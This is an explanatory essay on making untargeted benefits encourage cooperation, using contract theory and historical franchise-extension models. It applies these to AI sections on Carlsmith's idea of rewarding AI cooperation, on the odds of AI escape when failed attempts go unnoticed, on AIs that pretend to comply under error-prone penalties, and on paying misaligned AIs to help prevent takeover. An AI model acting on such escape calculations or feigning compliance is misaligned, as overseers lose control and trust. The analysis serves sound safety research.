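# How to Encourage Cooperation When Rewards Cannot Tell Cooperative from Uncooperative Agents

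## The problem of rewarding cooperation that no one can observe

Rewards usually encourage cooperation by going only to people who cooperate. Often, however, whoever offers the reward cannot see who cooperated. An employer may be unable to tell how hard each employee works, and so pays them all the same salary. A government may not know which of its officials take bribes, or which young men in a district are thinking of joining a rebellion. Any reward it offers will reach cooperative and uncooperative people alike, and it is not obvious why that would change how either group behaves.

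A salary illustrates the difficulty. An employer pays the same amount to an employee who works hard and one who does the minimum. A 10% raise benefits both equally and still gives the second no reason to do more. Some benefits that people receive regardless of effort can nevertheless change behaviour, and economists and game theorists have worked out a good deal about when they do.

An agent is anyone or anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a worker, an official, a firm, an armed group, or an AI system. An untargeted benefit is a good that agents receive whether or not they cooperated, because the giver cannot tell or does not check. A conditional reward is a good that the giver provides only to agents shown to have cooperated. The same benefit can be untargeted for one choice and conditional on another. For example, a salary is conditional on taking the job but untargeted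 with respect to effort.

### Hidden effort and the fixed wage

Economists call the employer's difficulty moral hazard, or hidden action. It arises when one party privately takes actions that affect an outcome another party cares about. Bengt Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) gives insurance, employment and the delegation of decisions as common cases. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016) traces the problem to a conflict of interest combined with behaviour that is hard to observe. For example, a driver with full insurance may become careless. Full cover for genuine accidents would do no harm if drivers were equally careful with or without insurance, or if the insurer could see every careless act. Since neither is true, insurers make drivers pay part of the cost.

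Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out the standard model. An agent chooses an effort level, e, that the employer cannot see. Output, x, depends on that effort and on luck. The employer can base pay on output, using some function s(x), but not directly on effort. The agent gets the value of the pay minus the cost of the effort, or u(s(x)) − c(e).

For the agent to choose the effort the employer wants, that effort must leave the agent at least as well off, on average, as any other level e′ would. This is the incentive constraint:

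E[u(s(x)) − c(e) | e] ≥ E[u(s(x)) − c(e′) | e′], for every e′ other than e.

A participation constraint also requires the job as a whole to be at least as good as what the agent could get elsewhere.

Now suppose the pay is a fixed sum, w. The term u(w) appears on both sides of the incentive constraint and cancels, which leaves c(e) ≤ c(e′). The agent therefore picks the effort level they find least burdensome, whatever the size of w. Doubling the wage makes more people willing to take the job but gives them no reason to work harder. Holmström assumes that the employer knows the agent's preferences and can accurately forecast the agent's behaviour, but lacks direct evidence of effort on which to base the pay.

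The usual remedy is to look for evidence of cooperation and make rewards depend on it, but this can backfire. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts, and concludes that firms typically do best to avoid powerful financial incentives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of teachers who might neglect creativity and independent thinking, which are harder to measure, if their pay depended on test scores. So employers sometimes have good reason to pay fixed salaries even when they could measure some of what their workers do.

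*What Motivates Effort* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) compared pay that depends on performance with pay that does not. In the experiment, 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Everyone earned a flat dollar. Workers who also earned 1 cent per 100 points, or roughly 15 to 25 cents each, scored 33 percent more than workers with no piece rate. A piece rate one tenth as large, worth about two cents over the whole task, still raised scores by 24 percent. Another group received an extra 40 cents as a token of appreciation and was told that their score would not affect their payment. This raised their effort only slightly, and by less than the two-cent piece rate did.

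The fixed-wage model predicts no response to the 40 cents, so the small response needs explaining. DellaVigna and Pope treat it as reciprocity, meaning that the gift makes the worker feel more inclined to do something for the employer. In separate field experiments, DellaVigna, List and colleagues found that unexpected gifts had no effect on workers' productivity, though they did lead people to do extra work. Gratitude therefore has an effect, but a weak and rather unpredictable one. The key-pressing task also left out most of the other ways a flat payment might influence effort. It lasted ten minutes and a lazy worker had no continuing job to lose, so the bonus, unlike many benefits outside the laboratory, was worth the same to diligent and idle workers.

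### Why only the best options matter

The incentive constraint contains one comparison for every alternative open to the agent, but only the comparison between its best cooperative option and its best uncooperative option matters. The best cooperative option is the way of cooperating that the agent values most. The best uncooperative option is the way of refusing, cheating, stealing or rebelling that it values most, counting the risk of failure. If the agent prefers the best cooperative option to the best uncooperative one, it also prefers it to every other uncooperative option. If it prefers the best uncooperative option, the constraint fails, even if cooperating is better than all the other uncooperative options.

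Improving a cooperative option that the agent would not have picked has no effect unless it becomes the agent's favourite. Closing off the most attractive way to cheat makes cheating only as unattractive as the next best way to cheat. A benefit can also change which option is best. For example, an employee who had planned to steal everything in the safe and leave the country might, once the job improves, prefer to stay and steal small amounts. The comparison must therefore be between the options that are best after the benefit is given.

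Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, described a choice of this kind in February 2025. An employee is deciding whether to hack into her company's payment system. Her best cooperative option is to keep doing her job, and its value depends on how much she likes the work and the salary. If she tries to steal, she thinks she has about an even chance of getting away with it. Success would bring her about $10 million, but she would have to leave her normal life and live abroad under another identity. She would also have to lie and steal, which she may dislike for its own sake. Failure could be fairly harmless if she never gets into the system, or very bad if the police find her.

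Suppose the company, knowing nothing of her plans, improves the pension of everyone on its staff. If she stays honest, she gets the whole improvement. If she steals and succeeds, she will be in hiding and can hardly claim a pension. If the company catches her, she is likely to lose her job and the pension that came with it. She keeps the improvement only if the attempt fails and nobody notices. The better pension therefore makes honesty more attractive relative to theft, even though the company offers it to everyone. A cash bonus that afternoon would add the same amount to both options, because she could keep it and still go ahead with the theft. It would not change her choice, leaving aside any change in how badly she wants the $10 million.

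A benefit's effect on the employee's choice depends on its relative gain, which is the value it adds to her best cooperative option minus the value it adds to her best uncooperative one. The relative gain is positive for the pension and zero for the cash. A positive relative gain favors cooperation, but it changes her choice only if it outweighs any preference she already had for stealing.

### Carlsmith's formulation

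The general version of this argument comes from writing about AI. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith considers how developers might dissuade an AI system from "going rogue", meaning seeking power in ways that nobody intended. One approach is to make good behaviour more attractive according to the AI's own values. Carlsmith calls this rewarding cooperation, where "reward" means something given in return for cooperating, not the score that developers use in training.

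One objection is that developers most want to influence the AIs that might misbehave without anyone noticing, and those AIs would receive the reward even if they misbehaved. Carlsmith answers that a reward can encourage cooperation without singling out cooperators, as long as it improves the best cooperative option, as the AI sees it, by more than it improves the best uncooperative one. He argues that it is often enough for the benefit to have larger or longer-lasting effects where humans stay in charge than where they don't.

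Carlsmith's example is a set of legal protections for all AIs, whether or not they cooperated. These protections are worth more to AIs that cooperate, because those AIs go on operating under the law that protects them. An AI that successfully goes rogue will mostly find itself in a world where that legal order no longer applies, so the protections are not worth much to it.

The example depends on the uncooperative act destroying whatever delivers the benefit, which is plausible for a successful rebellion but much less so for small-scale cheating. An AI that quietly does poor work on a task leaves the legal order intact and keeps its protections unless someone finds out.

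Carlsmith also argues that if a laboratory improves an AI's working conditions by the AI's own standards, the AI may be less inclined to attempt an escape, even if the laboratory cannot withhold those conditions from an AI whose attempts it never detects. This is because an AI that does not try to escape can expect to spend longer at the laboratory enjoying them. Carlsmith says the quantities "get a bit complicated" and does not work them out in the essay.

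Suppose an escape attempt has a one in twenty chance of success and nobody notices if it fails. An AI that tries it still has a nineteen in twenty chance of staying where it is and keeping its improved conditions. On average, it gives up only a twentieth of the improvement's value by trying, so the improvement is a weak reason not to try. The reason would be far stronger if the laboratory would notice most failures and withdraw the improvement. An argument in words can correctly conclude that better conditions discourage escape without showing whether the effect is large or close to nothing.

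Carlsmith recommends that developers make payment depend on cooperation where they can, rather than giving every AI the same benefits. For instance, they could pay an AI for a report of misconduct that they can check independently. They might also promise to investigate later, with better tools, and reward whichever AIs turn out to have cooperated. But there is a reason to give some benefits to every AI even when developers can tell which ones cooperated. If AIs are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, then uncooperative AIs are too, and they may be owed decent treatment regardless.

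### Rewards and threats

A giver could also widen the difference between the two options by making the uncooperative one worse. Carlsmith is very wary of using threats to do this. Carlsmith uses "threat" to mean, roughly, an action taken only or mainly to influence the other party through its dislike of that action. Retraining an AI that has misbehaved need not be a threat in this sense, even if the AI would rather avoid it.

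Carlsmith's objection to threats is partly moral. Developers may be creating beings with moral standing and then controlling both their motives and their options. Carlsmith finds it particularly disturbing to threaten those beings as well, especially without offering them a fair way out of the arrangement. At a minimum, any punishment would have to be limited, humane and proportionate, the standards that people apply to one another. Carlsmith doubts that even those standards are high enough, given the record of human criminal justice.

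The other part is prudential. Carrying out a threat makes things worse for another party when doing so no longer serves any other purpose. Carlsmith regards conflicts in which powerful agents do this to each other as basically the worst way the future could go, and does not want humans to start them. Carlsmith concedes that the game theory is complicated, and a defender of deterrence could fairly reply that human societies rely on threats of punishment every day. That reply is weaker when actions are hidden, because a punisher who cannot tell who cheated will sometimes punish people who did not, whereas giving a benefit to the wrong person wastes only the benefit.

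Withholding a benefit differs from inflicting a harm. Carlsmith is much more open to no longer paying a plumber who tried to steal from you than to hurting him, though he admits that the line can be hard to draw. The distinction matters because many untargeted benefits work by giving people something they could lose.

### How the relative gain can arise

Carlsmith offers an argument rather than data, and most of the relevant theory and evidence is older and comes from economics. A benefit given to cooperators and cheats alike can still affect cooperation in several ways. It may last only as long as the institutions that provide it, as in the example of legal protections. Cheats may be more likely to lose it, which is the idea behind efficiency wages, or pay above the going rate. It may make people richer and so change how much they want what cheating would bring, or raise the return on legitimate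 work so that they give up more by spending time on crime. A reward to a whole group can depend on a joint result that each member affects. Some offers attract cooperative people and put off the rest. Some of these effects may instead reduce cooperation. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a later proposal to grant AIs what is cheap to give unless developers catch them undermining control, acknowledges that opponents of a regime have more time to organise a rebellion when they no longer struggle for food. A benefit that rebels can seize may also give them a new reason to fight.

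## The condition an untargeted benefit must meet

All else equal, the more strongly the employee preferred stealing to begin with, the better the pension would have to be to keep her honest.

Let C be the value an agent places on its best cooperative option before anyone offers a benefit, and U the value it places on its best uncooperative option. The gap, G, is U − C. A positive gap means that the agent would rather not cooperate. If a benefit adds Δc to the best cooperative option and Δu to the best uncooperative one, the agent cooperates when

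C + Δc ≥ U + Δu.

Subtracting C and Δu from both sides gives the condition

Δc − Δu ≥ G.

The left-hand side is the relative gain. If the two sides are equal, the agent is indifferent. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) follows the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the payer wants, since a tiny change in payment would make the agent prefer to do so.

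A benefit can also reduce cooperation. An agent with a gap of −2 already cooperates, but it will stop if a benefit adds 5 to its best uncooperative option and only 1 to its best cooperative one.

The gap reflects everything that the employee in Carlsmith's example had to weigh, from her dislike of stealing to the risk of failure. Suppose an agent's best uncooperative option has a 0.3 chance of success. The agent values success at 100, after allowing for its distaste for the methods, and failure at −10, so the option is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−10) = 23. If cooperating is worth 14, the gap is 9. Nobody could measure a real worker's or official's preferences this precisely, so these figures only illustrate how the quantities are related.

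### The equal-gain case

Suppose that a benefit is worth B to the agent, that this value adds to whatever else the agent gets, and that the agent receives it in full whether or not it cooperates. Then Δc and Δu both equal B, so the relative gain is B − B = 0 and the condition becomes 0 ≥ G. This condition does not depend on B, so no amount of the benefit can change the agent's choice. An agent with a gap of 9 refuses to cooperate whether B is 1 or a million. The fixed wage in Holmström's model is an example of such a benefit, with effort as the cooperative act.

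The proof needs both assumptions. The first fails if the benefit makes the agent rich enough to care less about stolen money, because the benefit then does not simply add to the other payoffs. The second fails if agents sometimes lose the benefit when they cheat.

More elaborate payment schemes do not help if cooperation does not affect anything the giver can observe. Dütting and colleagues describe a result that Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz proved in 1991 about a payer who observes results but not actions. Even if the payer can attach any payment to any result, it cannot induce an action when another action, or a random mixture of other actions, produces the same results with the same probabilities and takes the agent less effort on average. The agent can expect the same pay from the easier alternative under any payment scheme.

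### Benefits that cheats receive less often

In most real cases, cheats keep the benefit some of the time. Let qc be the probability that the agent receives the benefit if it cooperates, and qu the probability if it does not. If the agent cares about averages, the benefit adds qc × B to the best cooperative option and qu × B to the best uncooperative one. The condition becomes (qc − qu) × B ≥ G. When qc is larger than qu, this means

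B ≥ G / (qc − qu).

The smaller the difference between the two probabilities, the larger the benefit must be. If they are equal, this is the equal-gain case. If cheats are more likely than cooperators to receive the benefit, a larger benefit increases the advantage of cheating.

Economists have long used the same formula for bonuses. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give a two-action version, in which the extra value of being paid for a good result must be at least the cost of effort divided by the increase in the chance of that result due to effort.

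A running example in Dütting and colleagues' survey illustrates this. An agent can make no effort, medium effort at a cost of 1, or high effort at a cost of 2. The payer sees only whether the result is worthless, modest or excellent. No effort always produces a worthless result. Medium effort produces an excellent result half the time and a modest one otherwise, while high effort produces an excellent result five times in six. High effort costs 1 more than medium effort and raises the chance of a bonus for excellence from 1/2 to 5/6. To induce high effort, the bonus must be at least 1 / (5/6 − 1/2) = 3. The payer's best contract pays exactly 3 for an excellent result and nothing otherwise.

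If the payer adds a payment of 1 for modest results, the agent drops to medium effort. Modest results are more common under medium effort, so the extra payment is worth 1/2 on average to an agent making medium effort and only 1/6 to one making high effort. The payer's average payment falls from 2.5 to 2, but the average value of the result falls from 6 to 4, which leaves the payer worse off.

For theft, corruption or revolt, it helps to separate success from failure. Let p be the probability that the uncooperative plan succeeds, qs the probability of still enjoying the benefit after success, and qf the probability of still enjoying it after failure. Then

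qu = p × qs + (1 − p) × qf.

In this example, the agent again has a gap of 9 and a 0.3 chance of success. Its chance of receiving the benefit is 0.9 if it cooperates (qc) and only 0.1 if it succeeds in its plan (qs), perhaps because it has to flee.

| Chance of keeping the benefit after success (qs) | After failure (qf) | Overall, without cooperating (qu) | Difference (qc − qu) | Smallest benefit that works |
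|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.87 | about 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | none |

The first three rows differ only in how often the giver notices a failed attempt and withdraws the benefit. If the giver notices every failure, a benefit of about 10.3 is enough. The required benefit rises to 20 if the giver notices one failure in three, and to 37.5 if it notices none. In the last row, the agent keeps the benefit as often as a cooperator does, even when its plan succeeds, so no benefit is large enough.

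The difference between the probabilities can also be written as a sum:

qc − qu = p × (qc − qs) + (1 − p) × (qc − qf).

The first term comes from losing the benefit if the attempt succeeds, and the second from losing it if the attempt fails. When failures go unnoticed, only the first term remains, and it shrinks as the chance of success falls. Better conditions therefore do little to discourage an AI from attempting an escape that has a one in twenty chance of success and no consequences for the AI if it fails.

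Lowering the uncooperative plan's chance of success also shrinks the gap. Carlsmith notes that securing cooperation takes more when the uncooperative plan is more likely to succeed. For the imaginary agent, with qf at 0.6, raising the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the gap from 9 to 20 and doubles the necessary benefit from 20 to 40. Cutting the chance to 0.2 makes the gap negative, and the agent cooperates without any benefit. Better security may therefore take fewer resources than a larger benefit.

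Credibility matters for a similar reason. If the agent thinks a promised benefit is only half as likely to arrive, whether or not it cooperates, all the probabilities halve and the necessary benefit doubles from 20 to 40. Doubts that apply only to cooperators raise the necessary benefit much more. For example, an armed group may expect payments to stop once it has disarmed but to continue as long as it remains dangerous. If such doubts reduce qc from 0.9 to 0.5 while qu stays at 0.45, the necessary benefit rises from 20 to 180. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) discusses a related idea from the theory of conflict, that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the weaker party may prefer to act while it still can.

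Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, derive a formula of the same form from natural selection, so it does not require agents that weigh their options. In their model, AI systems that attract more resources multiply faster. An aligned system uses a fraction c of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed one uses everything to multiply. Humans reward aligned systems with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. A reward of size B makes up for the resources used to serve humans when B ≥ c / (2s − 1). Here 2s − 1 is the difference between the two reward probabilities, and c takes the place of the gap. If s is 1/2, humans reward both kinds equally often, and selection never favors alignment, however large the reward.

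Some alignment can survive smaller rewards in this model because humans can also restore systems after failures that hit a whole family at once. Suppose a family faces such a failure in 2% of generations, incurs a 5% penalty for alignment, and cannot recover by itself. If humans restore only aligned systems, selection favors aligned behavior 40% of the time even with no other reward. This help matters more than its average size suggests, because a family that loses everything once has nothing left to multiply.

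### Agents that can take the benefit for themselves

In the cases so far, an uncooperative agent risked losing the benefit, but a strong agent may be able to take the same good without anyone's permission. An official who could pocket all of a port's customs revenue at little risk is unlikely to be swayed by an offer of a tenth of it.

If a successful rebel would certainly end up with the benefit, as with money or land, qs is 1. With the rest of the gap still at 9, qc at 0.9 and qf at 0.6, the necessary benefit is 50 when the rebellion has a 0.3 chance of success, compared with 20 when a successful rebel usually lost the benefit. At a 0.5 chance it is 90. Once the chance reaches 0.75, the agent is at least as likely to enjoy the benefit by rebelling as by cooperating, so no amount is enough. In practice the rest of the gap would probably grow too, which would raise the necessary benefit even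 faster.

Whether the good exists before the offer doesn't change this calculation, but its value to a successful rebel should be counted only once. That value is part of the original gap if the rebel could have seized the good anyway, and part of what the benefit adds to rebellion if the giver creates the good.

Carlsmith compares the problem to paying someone called Bob for help. The offer matters mainly if Bob can't very easily steal your money, including money you never offered him, or if he is at least somewhat averse to stealing it. He may also prefer to be paid if he wants the money now and stealing it would take a while.

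*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a small game of this kind. An AI wants zinc that humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. If nobody responds, stealing is better for the AI because it avoids paying the market price. Humans can retake the zinc and punish the theft, but they will do so only if responding hurts them less than losing the zinc. When that condition holds, the AI does better by buying, even if it cares nothing for the humans. Their leverage comes from being able to take the zinc back, and offering the AI more zinc would not replace that ability.

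Mohseni describes a limit on what trade can achieve once an AI no longer needs its partners. Suppose that humans need 20% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that this is also enough to sustain their work. An AI that cares nothing for them will agree to that share only if it would lose more than 20% of its productivity without them. Making the AI more productive does not change this threshold, because it multiplies what the AI gets with humans and without them by the same factor. Humans who can impose costs on the AI may secure the share even if it would lose less than that without them, but if the AI is fully independent of them, those costs must exceed 20% of everything it could produce. Mohseni is writing about bargains, but the giver of an untargeted benefit faces the same difficulty, because it too has to control something the agent would otherwise go without.

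An agent can lose its reason to cooperate even if it can replace only part of the giver's help. In Lo and Zhao's model, the family of AI systems that was aligned 40% of the time loses all reason to be aligned once its own ability to recover from failures reaches about 41% of humans' ability to restore it, even though humans never help the wrong systems.

### Two traps in comparing best options

Because only the best options count, Δc can be smaller than the improvement to an option. Suppose a young man who might join a militia values farming at 14 and training as an electrician at 8. If a government scheme raises the value of the training to 13, Δc is zero because he would still rather farm. If the scheme raises it to 18, training becomes his best cooperative option, but Δc is 4 because the first 6 of the 10 units of improvement only make training as good as farming.

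A similar thing happens with a contract that gives the agent a fixed share of the value it produces. In Dütting and colleagues' effort example, the agent makes no effort if its share is below 25%, medium effort between 25% and 50%, and high effort above that. Raising the share from 25% to 49% nearly doubles the agent's pay and makes high effort much more rewarding, but the agent still makes medium effort because that has also become more rewarding and remains its best option.

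The other mistake is to calculate how large a benefit must be from the agent's present plan alone. The agent may switch to another form of cheating, like the employee who stays to steal small amounts. For example, the imaginary agent might be able to quietly skim funds instead of openly revolting. Skimming is worth a little less to the agent than revolt, but the agent is much more likely to keep its benefits if it skims.

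| Option | Value before the benefit | Chance of receiving the benefit | Value with a benefit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 14 | 0.9 | 32 |
| Open revolt | 23 | 0.45 | 32 |
| Quiet cheating | 20 | 0.85 | 37 |

A benefit of 20 makes cooperation as good as revolt, as calculated, but the agent cheats quietly instead, because it prefers quiet cheating to revolt once the benefit exceeds 7.5. To make cooperation as good as quiet cheating, the benefit must be at least 6 / (0.9 − 0.85) = 120. In general, the giver has to calculate G / (qc − qu) for every uncooperative option the agent prefers to cooperation, and provide the largest result.

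The giver may still be happy with the outcome, since a government would usually prefer a corrupt militia leader to one marching on the capital. But a fall in open revolt is poor evidence that the benefit has produced cooperation, and quiet cheating may be harder to deal with later because it is harder to detect.

Penalties can push agents into disguise as well. Lo and Zhao give an example in which humans restrict the spread of AI systems that they judge to be self-directed, and misjudge one system in ten. Genuine service reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to serve by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. A penalty that cuts growth by 10% is too weak, and self-directed systems do best. With a 30% penalty, genuinely compliant systems do best. With a 90% penalty, systems that only pretend to comply overtake them, because humans still sometimes penalize compliant systems by mistake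 and the penalty is now severe. Only penalties between about 12% and 56% favor real compliance. Errors in punishment make disguise attractive here, whereas in the earlier example disguise was attractive because the benefit was easier to keep.

### The cost of paying everyone

A giver usually faces many agents with different gaps. The benefit changes the behavior only of agents whose gaps are positive but no larger than the relative gain. It also goes to agents who would cooperate anyway and to agents whose gaps are too large for it to change what they do.

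In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, 800 already cooperate, 50 have a gap of 9, and 150 have a gap of 30. The giver offers all of them a benefit of 20, which cooperators receive with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.45. The relative gain is 9, just enough to make the 50 agents with a gap of 9 cooperate. If each unit of value to an agent costs the giver one unit, the 850 agents who now cooperate cost an average of 18 each, and the other 150 cost an average of 9 each. The total cost is 16,650, or 333 for each agent whose behavior changed. If cheats who fail always went unnoticed, the benefit would have to be 37.5 and the total cost would be 32,400.

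A conditional reward would be cheaper. Suppose the giver can check what agents did, confirms cooperation 90% of the time, and never mistakes a cheat for a cooperator. A reward of 10 for confirmed cooperation then raises the expected payoff from cooperating by 9 and adds nothing to the payoff from cheating, which persuades the same 50 agents to cooperate. The giver pays an average of 9 to each of 850 cooperators, or 7,650 in all. Most of this still goes to the 800 who would have cooperated anyway, because the giver cannot tell them from the 50 who would have cheated without the reward.

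The saving is 9,000, so checking is worthwhile if it costs less than 9 per agent. If it costs more, the untargeted benefit is cheaper, even though much of it goes to agents who do nothing in return. This comparison leaves out the risk that agents fake the evidence, as the managers at Wells Fargo did.

The result depends heavily on how the gaps are distributed. If the 200 uncooperative agents all had a gap of 10, the same benefit of 20 would cost 16,200 and change nobody's behavior. Increasing it to 22.5 would make all 200 cooperate. A giver who tried only the smaller benefit might wrongly conclude that benefits do not work on these agents. After seeing the larger one succeed, a giver might also wrongly expect a further increase to achieve more, though all 200 already cooperate.

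Conditional rewards have the greatest advantage when each agent has only a slight influence on whether the benefit survives. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes paying AIs after the danger has passed if they cooperated when defecting would have helped other AIs seize power. Suppose an AI values a takeover at 100, and humans have a 90% chance of staying in control if it defects and a 91% chance if it cooperates. Under the proposal's inequality, a promised payment worth about 1.1 is enough to win its cooperation, because defecting would raise the chance of takeover by only one percentage point and forfeit a 91% chance of being paid.

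If humans instead paid every AI, whether or not it had cooperated, an AI would collect the payment 90% of the time after defecting and 91% of the time after cooperating. By cooperating, it would give up a one-percentage-point chance of takeover to gain a one-percentage-point chance of payment, so the payment would have to be worth at least as much as takeover. That is 100, or about 90 times the conditional reward. The proposal focuses on misaligned AIs partly because its author doubts that humans could afford to pay all AIs so generously.

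Some benefits cost little more to give to a thousand agents than to ten. Once a government has courts, extending a legal protection to one more person may cost less than working out who deserves to be excluded. The case for rewarding only cooperators is much weaker for such benefits than for cash.

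## Benefits that last only while the existing order lasts

A government can pay pensions or enforce rights for loyal citizens and secret rebels alike. If the rebels overthrow it, they also bring down the treasury that paid the pensions or the courts that enforced the rights. Their chance of still having the benefit after success, qs, is then close to zero, even though nobody checked who was loyal. Carlsmith's example of legal protections for AIs relies on the same effect.

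Economists have studied this effect mainly by asking why the rich men who controlled most Western governments in the nineteenth century gave the vote to poorer people, even though higher taxes followed. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich extended the vote to prevent revolution. They say smaller concessions would not have been enough, because the poor had no reason to expect them to last.

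### A model of the rich, the poor and the threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson's model has a poor majority and a rich minority that starts with all the political power. In each period the rich set a tax, and the revenue is divided equally among everyone. This is an untargeted benefit, since the model rules out payments aimed at particular people. The tax rate has a ceiling because, above a certain point, people would move their capital into home production, which the state cannot tax.

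The poor can revolt in any period. A revolt always succeeds and gives them all of the country's capital except the part it destroys. In quiet periods it would destroy everything, so nobody revolts. With probability q, a revolt would destroy less in a given period and becomes tempting. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) gives recessions as an example, since people then give up less by revolting.

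In the model, both sides first learn whether the current period is dangerous. The rich then either extend the vote to the poor or keep power and set a tax themselves. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote, they also set the tax, and by assumption nobody can take the vote away again.

To stay safe, the rich must leave the poor at least as well off as a revolution would. Let λ be the share of the population that is poor, H the total capital, A the income from each unit of capital, μ the share of capital that survives a revolution, and β the weight people give to the next period relative to this one. A revolution is then worth

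μAH / [λ(1 − β)]

to each poor person. This is an equal share of the surviving income, received in every period from then on. Because a revolt always succeeds, there are no failed rebels who go on collecting payments from the old regime. The outcome depends on how much the poor expect to receive if they stay peaceful.

### A two-period example

A hypothetical society of ten people lasts two periods. Eight are poor and earn 10 each per period, and two are rich and earn 110 each. The highest workable tax rate is 40 percent. At that rate, a poor person pays 4 and receives 12, ending up with 18 per period. A revolution would destroy 60 percent of the society's income of 300, leaving the eight poor with 15 each per period, or 30 over both periods.

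The first period is dangerous. If the second is dangerous too, the rich will have to raise each poor person's income to 15, because that is what each poor person could get from a revolution then. If the second period is quiet, the rich will pay nothing and each poor person will have only the 10 they earn.

| What happens in the first period | First period | Second period, on average | Total for each poor person |
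|---|---|---|---|
| No concession, threat returns with probability 0.2 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Highest payment, threat returns with probability 0.2 | 18 | 11 | 29 |
| Revolution | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Highest payment, threat returns with probability 0.6 | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| The poor get the vote | 18 | 18 | 36 |

When the threat is unlikely to return, the gap is 30 − 21 = 9. The highest payment the rich can make now has a relative gain of 8, which is slightly too small to close the gap, while the vote has a relative gain of 15, which is enough. Neither concession makes revolution more valuable, because successful rebels would take all the surviving income with or without the concession.

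The rich could promise to make the highest payment again in the second period, whether or not the threat returns. This would give the poor exactly as much as the vote does, and they would stay peaceful if they believed it. But once the danger has passed, the rich have no reason to pay, and the poor can see this in advance. Their power to revolt is temporary, so they would rather revolt now than accept a promise they can't enforce later. The vote solves this problem by changing who sets the tax in the second period.

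### Why a frequent threat can delay democracy

In the model's example, temporary payments are enough if the threat has at least a 0.4 chance of returning. A well-organised working class can therefore make it less necessary to give the poor the vote, because they can rely on being able to demand payment again.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, built a welfare state under its old rulers while Britain and France extended the vote. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only a few countries and explains facts that were already known. German men over 25 could vote from the 1870s, but a vote makes future payments credible only if it carries power over taxes. The German parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled voting in the countryside.

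Acemoglu and Robinson show that concern for their reputation can help the rich keep their promises to the poor without extending the vote, but only up to a point. The rich might keep paying in quiet periods for fear that the poor would otherwise revolt at the next opportunity. If they stop paying and the threat returns, however, they can still offer the vote, and the poor will do better by accepting it than by carrying out their revenge. The rich know this, so they have less to fear from breaking their word.

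The exact threshold in the original paper needs more caution because it is part of Proposition 1, which *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) identifies as the result that Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected. One difficulty arises if the society in the example lasts forever and people value each period at 0.9 of the one before. The original reasoning implies that the rich must extend the vote whenever the threat returns with a probability below about 0.58. But if the poor expect to get the vote the next time they are dangerous, they will accept one more temporary payment as long as that probability is above about 0.12. The rich can then put off reform, which undermines the expectation that they will grant it at the first threat. The central argument still holds when threats are rare enough.

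The assumption that the vote is permanent is also too strong. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2001 paper, the rich can respond to democracy with a coup, and they have a motive to do so because democracy redistributes their income. The paper concludes that very unequal societies may alternate between regimes. A concession can still work when the poor have some doubt that it will last. If a coup in the two-period example would return the poor to an income of 10, the vote still prevents revolution as long as the poor put the chance of a coup at no more than 75 percent.

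### Giving away land

Land reform requires less trust than a series of payments, because the rich hand over the asset that produces the income. Herschel Grossman's *Production, Appropriation, and Land Reform* (1994) analyses it as a way for landowners to protect themselves against seizure. In the two-period example, the rich could give each poor person enough land to raise their earnings from 10 to 15. This would match what the poor could get from a revolution in both periods, without the rich having to promise anything about the second. It would cost the rich 40 per period, compared with 64 if the poor had the vote and chose the highest tax.

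The new owners still have to believe that they will keep the land, and a title is worth little if the old landlords control the courts. Unlike a pension, land may also stay with its owner through a revolution. If peasants expect to keep their new plots whoever wins, the plots make both peace and revolt more attractive, so they add less to the advantage of peace over revolt.

Acemoglu and Robinson give Taiwan and South Korea as examples. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in its 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both faced a threat of revolution that the new communist government in China had intensified, and neither became a democracy until much later. The timing fits the theory, but since both countries carried out reforms, comparing them cannot reveal what would have happened without reform.

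Rulers who redistribute land under threat of revolt may also give some of it to particular supporters, so the reform is not always an untargeted concession to the poor. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) models an autocrat who confiscates and redistributes land to prevent democratic change, and who gives some of it to members of the elite to strengthen their loyalty.

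### Riots and the Great Reform Act

The most detailed tests of the theory concern Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, which moved parliamentary seats to the growing industrial cities and modestly extended the vote. The Whigs, who had recently come into government, supported the reform, and most Tories opposed it. The general election of spring 1831 was in effect a referendum on the bill.

Between that election and the previous one, landless farm workers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines across much of southern and eastern England in what became known as the Swing riots. Most constituencies were small market towns or villages, so some voters saw the violence up close while others only heard about it.

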